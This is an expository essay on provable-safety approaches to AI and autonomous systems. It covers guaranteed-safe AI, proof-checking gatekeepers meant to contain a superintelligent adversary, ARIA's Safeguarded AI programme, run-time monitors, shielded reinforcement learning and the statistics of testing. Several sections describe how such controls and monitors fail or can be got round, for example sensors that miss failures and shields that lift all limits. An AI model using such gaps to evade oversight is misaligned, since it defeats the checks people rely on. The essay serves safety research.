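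| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1: improvised tests; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever; 8: a search with known coverage after a finite time | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that only verifiers of grade 8 or above give strong guarantees. But a strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model, because even a perfect proof about a black-box simulator applies only to the simulator.

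The highest grade of world model is no model at all, which severely limits what anyone can prove. Without a model, no one can prove that a moving cart will avoid collisions, because there are possible worlds in which any moving cart hits something. But even in those worlds, the cart's program could satisfy the rule "never send a command for more than 10 m/s".

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to learn or write the model for something like an economy. They suggest keeping many candidate theories, weighted by probability, because learned models often give high confidence to wrong predictions in new situations. To model people, they suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. The robot that brakes when anyone comes within 7 m uses such a model, since it allows for a person running in any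 direction.

The specification can be just as hard to write. Under one definition in the paper, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default and a different event would have led to a better one. A robot that parks in front of a fire exit causes harm if someone is hurt as a result, because the default was leaving unhurt and parking elsewhere would have prevented the injury. A robot that fails to bring an unexpected present causes no harm, because nobody is worse off than the default. To apply this definition, somebody has to choose the default, and working out what would have happened otherwise again requires a world model.

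Dalrymple and colleagues also include doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an agent proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose that ε is one in a million and a robot makes ten decisions a second. The bound is about 96% after an hour, 42% after a day and 0.2% after a week. This requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors. The robot may well do much better than the bound, because many errors in a model are harmless.

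They also suggest approving an AI only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This makes each guarantee stronger, but 168 consecutive one-hour approvals give the same bound for the week as one week-long approval, unless someone checks and improves the model in between. Nobody can derive ε from the model itself, so an engineer would have to compare the model's predictions with millions of real steps to estimate it.

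### Machines that demand a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proofs to defend against an opponent more intelligent than any person. Dangerous equipment would operate only with a proof that the action is safe. A program would come with a proof that it meets a formal specification, and a chip would check the proof before running the program. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would have similar locks.

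Nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the program, and the proof checker could be simple. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line checker that can handle proofs in all of mainstream mathematics.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that this is the only path to controllable AI on Gödel's completeness theorem, not his incompleteness theorems. The completeness theorem states that any sentence true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and a sufficiently powerful AI might find it.

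This is right for a single computer with a complete and correct description, but it doesn't follow for a computer in an environment. The lack of a proof shows only that the property fails in some model of the axioms, and the real world may be a different model. For example, nobody can prove from the axiom that b lies between 2.5 and 5 that 12 m of clearance is enough at 10 m/s. But if the building's floor is always dry, an opponent can't use the cart's controls to make it hit the obstacle after it starts to brake.

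The opposite mistake, assuming that a proof about the model must hold in the world, is more dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what is provably impossible", but this is guaranteed only if the proof's axioms are true. If they are false, the AI may be able to do what the proof excludes, as row-hammer attacks did when they changed memory cells without writing to them.

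### Does a world model solve the problem or move it?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is close enough to the real world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

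Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, who have also defended provably safe AI together, co-wrote the 2024 proposal with others. It gives two answers to this kind of objection. The first is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes them explicit. Threat modelling does depend on such beliefs, since a list of threats omits whatever nobody thought of. But this answer doesn't show that writing the beliefs in a formal language is worth the work. One line about the cart's brakes is enough to prove a theorem about every floor in the range, but a chatbot's designers might spend years modelling what people believe and still convince nobody that the model was accurate.

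The second answer is that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This seems weaker, because an AI could do harm by knowing about a single weakness, while a proof of safety has to account for all of them. An accurate model might also exist only inside the dangerous AI, in a form that nobody could read. Dickson's worry that help with modelling would arrive too late also applies here.

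Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection is about neural networks. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating its rounded arithmetic as exact simplifies the problem, but he thinks it also makes the conclusions irrelevant.

Tegmark and Omohundro largely accept that networks are too messy to verify. They expect a network to learn a skill and other AI tools to convert what it learned into ordinary code with a proof. They argue that the conversion needn't reduce performance, because networks are better than other software at learning but not at running what they have learned. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning where machine learning is strongest. Only attempts at the conversion can settle the disagreement. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the alternative of leaving the network as it is and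 verifying each output, but this requires a good world model when the outputs affect the world.

Dickson doubted guarantees for the physical world, and Omohundro answered with the example of bridges, many of which have stood for hundreds of years. Engineers have rules for designing bridges and know when those rules apply, and a computer could check a proof that a new design follows them.

Engineers use over-approximation when they design bridges for heavier loads than they expect, but they had to learn which design rules work. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. A proof that a bridge followed the rules of 1870 would have given little assurance that it would stand. Designers of a new kind of agent may also lack a theory good enough to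 give them reliable rules.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof of safety might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories seem completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. Their reply is convincing about the laws of physics, but the cart's designers had trouble only with the state of the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

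### A lock, a chip, a power grid and a human body

Some of these disagreements arise because people have different tasks in mind. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. A proof about the lock's electronics is realistic, but a proof about the physical lock would also have to account for drills and explosives. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device. They would like proofs that sensors detect every physically possible attack, but nobody knows how to list all possible attacks. Omohundro has also described a narrower aim, which is to prove that adversaries of a specified class cannot break specified safety rules. This is much easier to prove, though someone still has to judge whether the real adversary belongs to the class.

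The two sides are closest on chips and software. Because a chip's circuits correct small errors in voltage, its designers can allow for any disturbance below a limit with almost no loss of usefulness. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software. He objects only to treating this as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

A power grid is harder. The University of Oxford's 2025 announcement *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes a project on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in Great Britain. The researchers want to use AI programs that each make local decisions. Grid operators have so far avoided such programs because they lack safety guarantees.

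The physics of a power grid is well understood, but over-approximation can be expensive. If a million car chargers draw 7 kilowatts each, a model that lets them all switch on together requires 7 gigawatts of supply. If each charger is on a tenth of the time, independently of the others, total demand almost always stays close to 0.7 gigawatts. The probabilistic model therefore requires about a tenth of the supply, but it only holds if the chargers are independent. If the same software controls them all and reacts to a drop in price at midnight, they may all switch on at once.

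The critics' case is strongest on the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues count building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro's larger plan also calls for biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds's estimate of a thousand years of progress in microbiology applies to those designs, not to the synthesiser.

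Designers could try to stay safe by letting the machine make only sequences that people have already used without harm. That would require no model of the body, but the machine could never make a new medicine. To allow a new sequence, designers would need to know what it does, which is the knowledge they lack.

### What happened to ARIA's programme

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It grew out of Dalrymple (2023), *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which suggested combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

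ARIA's programme at first had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act in places like a power grid only with a quantitative guarantee. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. The £18 million went to the tools instead. ARIA later dropped the second phase of its applications to physical systems, though existing projects continued. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

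Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software, including seL4, could withstand testers' sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

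In August 2026, ARIA moved the programme into a research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The programme kept its remit and active funding, so the important changes of aim had come earlier. A more recent version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will then attack each system.

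ARIA's reported results from the physical applications are early. A team working on medicine supplies interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of supply chains, and identified promising uses. It is still working with companies to build and test systems. This is useful work on world models, but it is not yet evidence that a gatekeeper can keep an AI safe in a real supply chain.

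ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress and does not cite any failure to model physical systems. Ammann still plans to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But the programme has moved first to software, where engineers can write down most of the environment axioms, and has postponed the harder test of the original idea.

### When proofs become cheap

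Proof used to take too much work for most software, but that is changing quickly. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system automatically proved 56.5% of the theorems in one large library in 2020, and that a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. By October 2026, AI systems were writing large amounts of machine-checked mathematics.

Ammann expects that as proof becomes easier, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. This seems right, but easier proofs can also improve the models engineers use. When a proof takes months, a team has good reason to choose one crude bound, such as b ≥ 2.5, for every floor. If proofs take almost no time, the team can prove a separate result for each type of floor and let the cart drive faster on the dry ones. It can also weaken each assumption in turn to find out which ones the conclusion needs.

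For more complicated systems, Ammann hopes to use neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence implies the property that designers want. For the cart, the quantity x + u²/5 is a certificate, because it never increases and so limits how far the cart can go. Trying to find such a quantity by hand may be hopeless for a neural network that controls a power grid, but an AI could learn one, and a much simpler program could check it.

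Making proofs easier to produce also creates a new danger. Suppose a large world model contains the statement that the cart always brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more and, a thousand pages later, the statement that it brakes at 2 m/s² on wet paint. If the model also includes wet paint on some of the floor, its statements contradict each other. Ordinary logic then allows a proof of anything, including that the cart is safe at any speed. A person might never combine the two statements, but an AI searching for a proof of safety could do so without anyone noticing. Engineers can use the same AI to look for contradictions first, but not finding one doesn't prove there are none.

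The benefit of easier proof depends on what was missing before. For a web server or a chip, engineers could already state most of the assumptions, and the main obstacle was the labour of proving the design correct. For the cart, a faster prover can make better use of a measurement of the floor, but somebody still has to take the measurement. For the DNA synthesiser, even an instant prover would lack the axioms needed to show that a new sequence was harmless.

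## Can an agent notice that its assumptions have failed?

The cart receives no signal when someone mops the floor, but it can measure its own speed, so it could test the assumption about its brakes while it drives. A program that checks during operation whether observations still fit the assumptions of a proof is called a run-time monitor. Designers who use one do not have to show in advance that an assumption will always hold, as long as they can detect its failure early enough to do something safe.

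### From a proof to a check

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, accept that no model of a physical system is ever quite right. A proof about the wrong model can even be worthless. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of someone who renames a file that describes a bouncing ball to "car" and proves it safe, which makes no actual car safer. Mitsch and Platzer therefore derive from each proved model a condition that a computer can check against the real system.

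Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds m litres and now contains x. A controller sets the net flow f into the tank, and sets it again after at most ε seconds. It may choose any flow for which

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Before the next decision, the contents grow by at most fε, which is no more than the space left in the tank, m − x, so the tank cannot overflow. For example, if the tank has a capacity of 1 litre and contains 0.6 litres, and ε is 2 seconds, the flow can be at most 0.2 litres per second.

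The simplest monitor would check whether the tank is overflowing, but by then it would be too late. Mitsch and Platzer check instead whether each step fits the model. Let x be the previous reading, x⁺ the new one, f the flow in between and t the time that has passed. The step fits if

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + ft, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

Suppose the tank contains 0.6 litres and the controller lets in 0.1 litres per second for 2 seconds. The gauge should then read 0.8 litres. If it reads 0.9, something is happening that the model leaves out, even though the tank has not yet overflowed.

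A theorem prover can derive this condition, so engineers don't have to work it out by hand. It tries to prove that some run of the model leads from the old readings to the new ones, but it can't finish because the readings aren't known yet. The conditions it couldn't prove become the monitor, which completes the proof during operation by checking them against the actual readings. For a tank, a cruise control, a speed-limit system and a robot, the prover automatically produced checks on the controller in between 0.3 and 23.4 seconds. The longest check has 163 operations, so a computer can evaluate it almost instantly.

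Real gauges and clocks are never exact, so an exact equation would cause constant false alarms. Mitsch and Platzer therefore also give a model that allows for limited errors in the gauge, the clock and the flow.

The complete method has three checks in each cycle:

1. The model monitor compares the last two readings, as above.
2. The controller monitor examines the next action before the valves receive it. Any program can propose the action, even one that nobody has verified, because the monitor rejects everything that the proved controller could not have chosen.
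3. The prediction monitor calculates whether the action would still be safe if the physics deviated from the model by up to a fixed amount until the next reading.

If a check fails, the system switches to a fallback, which for the tank is to drain it.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with two of these monitors and a controller that ran every 2 seconds. After 4 seconds, the controller commanded too much inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one to drain the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an extra 0.05 litres per second entered the tank. The controller monitor did not intervene, because the controller's commands were all permissible. The model monitor detected the extra water at 14 seconds, when about 0.1 litres had come in. Because the disturbance was small, draining the tank then kept it from overflowing.

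### What follows if every check passes

The theorem about the model monitor guarantees that the present state is safe if the system started in a state that the proof allows and every pair of consecutive readings has satisfied the monitor. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes this as the new state inheriting the safety proof.

This theorem covers the past and the present, but not the next two seconds, in which a pipe could burst. The prediction monitor covers those seconds if the real physics stays within the fixed deviation from the model. Mitsch and Platzer say that without such a limit nobody can guarantee safety, however good the controller. Without the limit, the monitor still detects deviations when measurements are taken, but the fallback is only a best effort.

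The method replaces one environment axiom with weaker ones. Designers no longer have to assume that the tank will always behave as the model describes. They only have to assume that it will not depart from the model by more than a certain amount before the next reading, and that the readings are accurate to within a known error. These assumptions are more likely to be true, but monitoring cannot confirm that they will hold in the future.

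Translating a monitor from a formula into machine code can also introduce mistakes. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to verify the translation from the model to the running program, and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. With that translation verified, safety depends on whether the model describes the physical surroundings accurately, which the monitors check.

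### The cart with a monitor

The cart is moving at 10 m/s toward an obstacle 12 m away. Its proof assumes that it brakes at 5 m/s², but the floor is wet, so it brakes at only 2.5 m/s². Its monitor reads the speed every 0.1 seconds.

A tenth of a second after the brakes come on, the cart's speed should be 9.5 m/s, but the monitor measures 9.75 m/s and raises an alarm. The alarm is correct and very early. The cart has covered about 1 m, so the obstacle is 11 m away, and the cart needs another 9.75²/5 ≈ 19 m to stop. Its only fallback is to brake fully, which it is already doing, so it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, the same speed as without a monitor.

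A less accurate speedometer delays the alarm. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s, the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.4 m/s. After T seconds, the measured loss of speed is at least 5T − 0.4 on the dry floor and at most 2.5T + 0.4 on the wet floor. These ranges overlap until T = 0.32 s, and by then the cart has covered about 3 m.

The cart could instead test its brakes before it needs them. It has to brake hard, because braking at only 1 m/s² would slow it equally on a wet or dry floor. The test has to last about a third of a second and start more than 20 m from the obstacle. If the floor is wet, the cart keeps braking and stops in time. If the floor is dry, the cart slows to 8.4 m/s during the test, then releases the brakes and speeds up again.

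Each test takes time and energy and jolts the load. It also measures only the floor under the wheels. If the obstacle comes into view only at 12 m, for instance around a corner, the cart must rely on an earlier test. If the cart tests every ten seconds, the last test may have been almost 100 m back, and the puddle may be in between. The proof then needs an axiom about how much a floor can change over a given distance.

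The other remedy is a reserve of distance, which is what the prediction monitor would enforce. If its designers allow for braking as weak as 2.5 m/s², the cart must brake as soon as its distance from the obstacle falls to

u²/5 + 0.1u,

where u is its speed and the second term covers the tenth of a second before the next check. At 10 m/s, that is 21 m. This handles the wet floor without any test, but like any over-approximation it makes the cart slower on dry days.

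The two remedies work better together. The cart can treat every floor as wet until a test shows it is dry, and then drive faster until it reaches a part of the building where the floor may be different.

The assumption also needs some slack. A monitor that checks for 5 m/s² would raise a false alarm on a slightly damp floor where the cart still stops in time, while one that checks for 4.2 m/s² would not. Operators who get many false alarms will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

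### Assumptions about people

The same approach works for assumptions about what people do. When Dennis and colleagues verified the rescue robot's decisions, they let its sensor report anything, which is cautious but makes a computer explore a great many cases. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, measured how much of this work an assumption saves and what happens when the assumption is false.

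Ferrando and colleagues verified a cruise control agent that receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. These give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations at any moment. They required, roughly, that once the car has believed that conditions are safe, it will always either be braking or come to believe this again. When they allowed every combination, the model checker explored 949 states and took almost 19 minutes. They then assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and accelerate only when it is safe, which reduced the proof to 355 states and less than five minutes.

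Ferrando and colleagues also wrote a second version of the agent that never overrules the driver. The model checker can prove the requirement for this version only with the assumptions, because without them a driver could keep accelerating in unsafe conditions and prevent the car from ever braking. In a motorway simulator, however, they could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. Their monitor logged an error naming the violated assumption at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

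The monitor only recorded the violation, so it would not have protected anyone in that car. It is more useful during testing, before the car is on the road. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), a longer account of the work, proposes running it then. When the monitor reports something the developers had not foreseen, they change the assumption, repeat the proof and test again. After deployment, an alarm should hand control to a person or a failsafe system, or start further reasoning about whether the car is still safe.

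One formal description of the permitted events generates both the model for the proof and the monitor, which makes it harder for the two to become inconsistent. Ferrando and colleagues still wanted an argument that the generated model matches the description. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) find that engineers still often make separate safety arguments during development and operation, and that these fragmented arguments cannot adapt when the system changes.

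### Learning within proved limits

Monitors can also restrict a reinforcement learning agent, which tries actions and gradually comes to prefer those that earn more reward. Such an agent may try something disastrous while it learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer let the agent choose only among actions that pass the controller monitor, as long as the model monitor detects no mismatch between the last step and the model. They prove that if the model is accurate, every state the agent reaches is safe, even during training.

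They tested this on a simulated car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they tested what each agent had learned from 12,848 starting positions, leaving out those where a crash was unavoidable.

| Outcome | With proved limits | Ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 10,492 |
| Falls behind and loses the other car | 12,375 | 2,284 |
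| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 |

The proved limits prevented crashes, as intended, and the restricted agent also succeeded more often than the unrestricted one. But it still lost the other car from 96% of the starting positions, since keeping up with it depended on what the agent had learned. Fulton and Platzer used a very simple learning method and describe the experiments as preliminary.

They then made the model wrong by moving the cars two units closer together with 5% probability. The agent with proved limits crashed from three to seven starting positions, depending on how long it had trained, while the ordinary agent crashed from more than 10,500.

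When the model fails, ModelPlex switches to a fallback, but this agent may take any action at all. Fulton and Platzer reason that the limits came from a model that no longer applies, so nothing justifies enforcing them. In a variant, the agent tries to return to conditions that the model describes. This variant reduced crashes from 41 to 34 when they raised the probability of a disturbance to 50%. Complete freedom would be a bad idea for the cart, because full braking is the best response to an obstacle on any floor, whether or not the proof still holds.

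Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent several models instead of one. The agent takes only actions that are safe according to every model it still holds, and it discards a model when an observation contradicts it. For example, a cart that has 12 m of clearance and holds both a dry model and a wet model would stay below 7.7 m/s. If a brake test then ruled out the wet model, the cart could go almost 11 m/s. The agent can also choose actions to rule out a model. If every wrong model can always be exposed by some safe action, the probability that the agent has discarded all the wrong models approaches one over time.

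In Fulton and Platzer's main experiment, an unknown factor changed how strongly the following car accelerated and braked. The factor stayed the same within a training run but could change between runs. Over 1,000 runs, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method, and it earned more reward. All of this was in simulation, with monitors they had translated into Python by hand.

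The safety theorem again assumes realizability, meaning that one of the agent's models is accurate. When this assumption fails, the algorithm can remove all restrictions just as the agent discovers that its models are wrong. Suppose there is oil on the floor and the cart brakes at only 1 m/s². The first hard braking contradicts both models, so the agent discards both. The algorithm permits any action that is safe according to every remaining model, so with no models left, it permits every action. A designer would have to add a fallback for this case.

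A floor that is wet only in places causes the same trouble, because an agent that discarded a model on a dry stretch does not get it back when it reaches a puddle. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models when the agent begins a new subtask, such as approaching a crosswalk after an intersection, but reaching a puddle does not begin a new subtask. Work on these problems continues. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) cites both papers and uses proofs with parameters, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is about agents in changing environments.

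### Failures that a monitor misses

A monitor can only use what the sensors measure. If the buried person crawls into a square that the rescue robot has already searched, the robot's readings are the same as if the rubble were empty. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state, but no calculation can distinguish two situations that produce identical readings. The robot would need another sensor, such as a microphone, or to search the squares again.

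This limit is mild when the assumption concerns something the agent already measures, like the cart's deceleration. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis discusses using run-time monitoring to validate the assumptions behind proofs about an agent's decisions, and this works well for many assumptions. For example, a lifting robot can confirm each message it receives, so the searcher can detect that the radio has failed.

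The sensors also depend on assumptions. If the tank's gauge sticks, the monitor detects the fault as soon as water flows in and the reading doesn't rise. But suppose the gauge always reads 0.2 litres too low. When the tank contains 0.8 litres, the gauge reads 0.6, so the controller may let in 0.2 litres per second for 2 seconds. The tank is full after one second, and by the next reading 0.2 litres have spilled onto the floor. The monitor raises an alarm only at that reading, because the gauge reads 0.8 and the model predicts 1.0. Comparing readings with each other reveals a change in the gauge's error, but it can miss a constant error until the tank overflows.

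Cameras are harder to trust than gauges. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues point out in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that the neural networks that interpret images have no formal specification and are sensitive to small changes in the environment. If a camera could recognise wet floors, the cart would not need its brake tests, but the proof would then depend on the camera being right in every kind of lighting.

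A monitor also needs time to work, and it has less when the failure is fast. The tank gained only a tenth of its capacity between two readings, which left plenty of time. On the wet floor, an alarm could have helped only if it came before the cart began braking.

### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

The fallback has to work in conditions that the model did not cover, so it should depend on few assumptions, and these should differ from the ones that failed. Draining the tank works whether the extra water comes from a faulty valve or from rain, as long as the outlet is open and drains water faster than it comes in. A factory robot can usually cut the power to its motors and let its brakes hold it, which is safe for almost any kind of stop. The limits of monitoring do little harm in such systems, because a false alarm wastes some work and a true one leads to a safe state.

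An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback is to keep flying by simpler means until it can land. That requires wings, fuel and some working controls for perhaps another hour. Even a normally protective action can do harm in some situations. Blocking reverse thrust prevents a catastrophe in the air, but it made matters worse on the runway at Warsaw.

Sometimes a fallback exists only for a while. Before take-off, pilots work out the highest speed at which they can still brake within the runway. If an engine fails below that speed, they stop, but above it they have to take off on the remaining engine. The cart has a similar limit, 20 m before the obstacle if the floor is wet, but it has no other option once it has passed that point. A nursing robot that has lifted a patient halfway out of bed can neither let go nor freeze for long, so its designers would have to plan a safe way to put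 the patient down from every position, using only the parts that still work.

Handing control to a person helps only if that person has time to understand the situation. A remote operator has that time when a delivery robot is stationary, but not when a cart will hit something in a second and a half.

A chatbot can refuse to answer, which is a safe fallback for most questions as long as something triggers the refusal before the answer goes out. There is no such trigger for the requirement that no answer ever misleads anyone, because the misunderstanding happens later, in a reader whom the chatbot does not observe. By then the chatbot cannot take the answer back.

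## How much confidence do proof and testing give together?

Once the cart is so close to an obstacle that it can only brake, a monitor can no longer help. The cart's designers therefore need to know in advance how often the brakes are worse than the proof assumes. They can estimate this by testing the brakes many times and counting the failures.

### What a run of successes shows

Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability p, and that no trial affects another. The probability of n trials without a failure is then

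(1 − p)ⁿ.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a p of 1% is no longer believable, because such a run would have a probability of less than one in ten trillion. A p of one in 100,000 is still perfectly believable. To draw a line between them, statisticians often look for the p that would give the run a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

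p ≈ 3/n.

With n = 3,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true failure rate were any higher, at least 95% of such test series would contain a failure. Statisticians therefore say "with 95% confidence" that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4,740 trials in total to make the same claim, because the probability of at most one failure is about e^(−np) · (1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is 4.74.

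The rule is practical for modest claims, but showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles of testing self-driving cars would need. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

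That gives only an upper limit on the fatality rate. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, testers would need to record 96 deaths, since a count of x random events is typically uncertain by about √x, and 1.96 × √96 is 20% of 96. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A larger fleet would cover that distance sooner. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test a claim about the injury rate.

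Aircraft software has to meet much stricter requirements. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) derives the required failure rate from a fleet's total flying hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 10 million hours in its lifetime. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail in ten ways that could cause a catastrophe, then each type of failure has to happen less than about once in a billion hours for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime.

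At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers who ran one copy until it failed would wait over a million years, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years. (Kalra and Paddock mention neither this paper nor a similar one by Littlewood and Strigini, as Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list, noted with disappointment.)

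Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to shorten testing. One is to keep repairing the program and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

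Separate teams can also write several versions of the program, and the system can use the output that most versions agree on. This works extremely well if the versions fail independently. However, when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nobody can test highly reliable versions for independence. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years will probably not show any joint failures.

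### Adding up the doubts

With a proof, designers can divide the question into parts. An agent with a conditional guarantee can cause harm only if the environment violates the assumption φ, the proof contains an error, or the requirement ψ permits harm. The probability that at least one of these is the case cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities:

P(harm) ≤ P(φ is false) + P(the proof is flawed) + P(ψ is wrong).

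The sum is never too low, but it can be too high because it counts a case twice when two things go wrong together. Unlike the argument for voting, this holds even when the failures are not independent.

The cart has 12 m of clearance at 10 m/s, and its proof assumes that it brakes at 4.2 m/s² or more. Testers make it brake hard 3,000 times on floors chosen at random from those where it will work, and it reaches the assumed deceleration every time. By the 3/n rule, the assumption fails in at most about 0.1% of stops. Suppose the designers also allow 0.01% for an error in the proof and 0.1% for a hazard that the requirement overlooks, such as a crate sliding off during hard braking and hitting somebody. The three allowances add up to about 0.21% per stop.

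These percentages have different consequences for a fleet. If a thousand carts each make one emergency stop a day, a 0.1% chance of poor braking on each stop means about one violation a day across the fleet. A 0.1% chance that the requirement is wrong means that probably no cart has the problem, but if one does, they all do, so adding carts would not average out the uncertainty.

Nobody has good figures for how often proofs contain errors. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects cases, describes its evidence as anecdotal. The mathematician Ralph Boas reportedly said, while editing a review journal, that most of the new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers before a publisher could reprint them, and only one paper was beyond repair. A flawed proof of a true theorem does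 no harm, so this term of the sum is probably too high. A proof checker reduces it further, though the tools can have faults of their own, such as those IronFleet's developers ran into.

The same essay quotes a story about the other terms. The mathematician Richard Hamming agreed to check a calculation of the probability that a test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed correct, but Hamming did not know whether the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen were right, because nobody could have done experiments at the energies involved. The man who had given him the calculation replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

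### Why not simply test for collisions?

The testers could have placed a foam block 12 m ahead of the cart and counted how often the cart hit it. After 3,000 trials without a collision, they would have had the same limit of 0.1%, without a model or a proof. For that speed and distance, the proof doesn't help, and relying on it adds a small doubt because it may be wrong.

The proof becomes useful when the speed or the distance changes. The trials with the foam block apply only to stopping from 10 m/s within 12 m. If the cart has to approach a shelf at 5 m/s and stop within 3 m, the testers must move the block and repeat the trials. The deceleration measurements still apply, and they give a stopping distance of 5²/(2 × 4.2), just under 3 m. With the proof, the same 3,000 stops support a claim about every combination of speed and distance that satisfies the formula, as long as the brakes work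 equally well at all these speeds.

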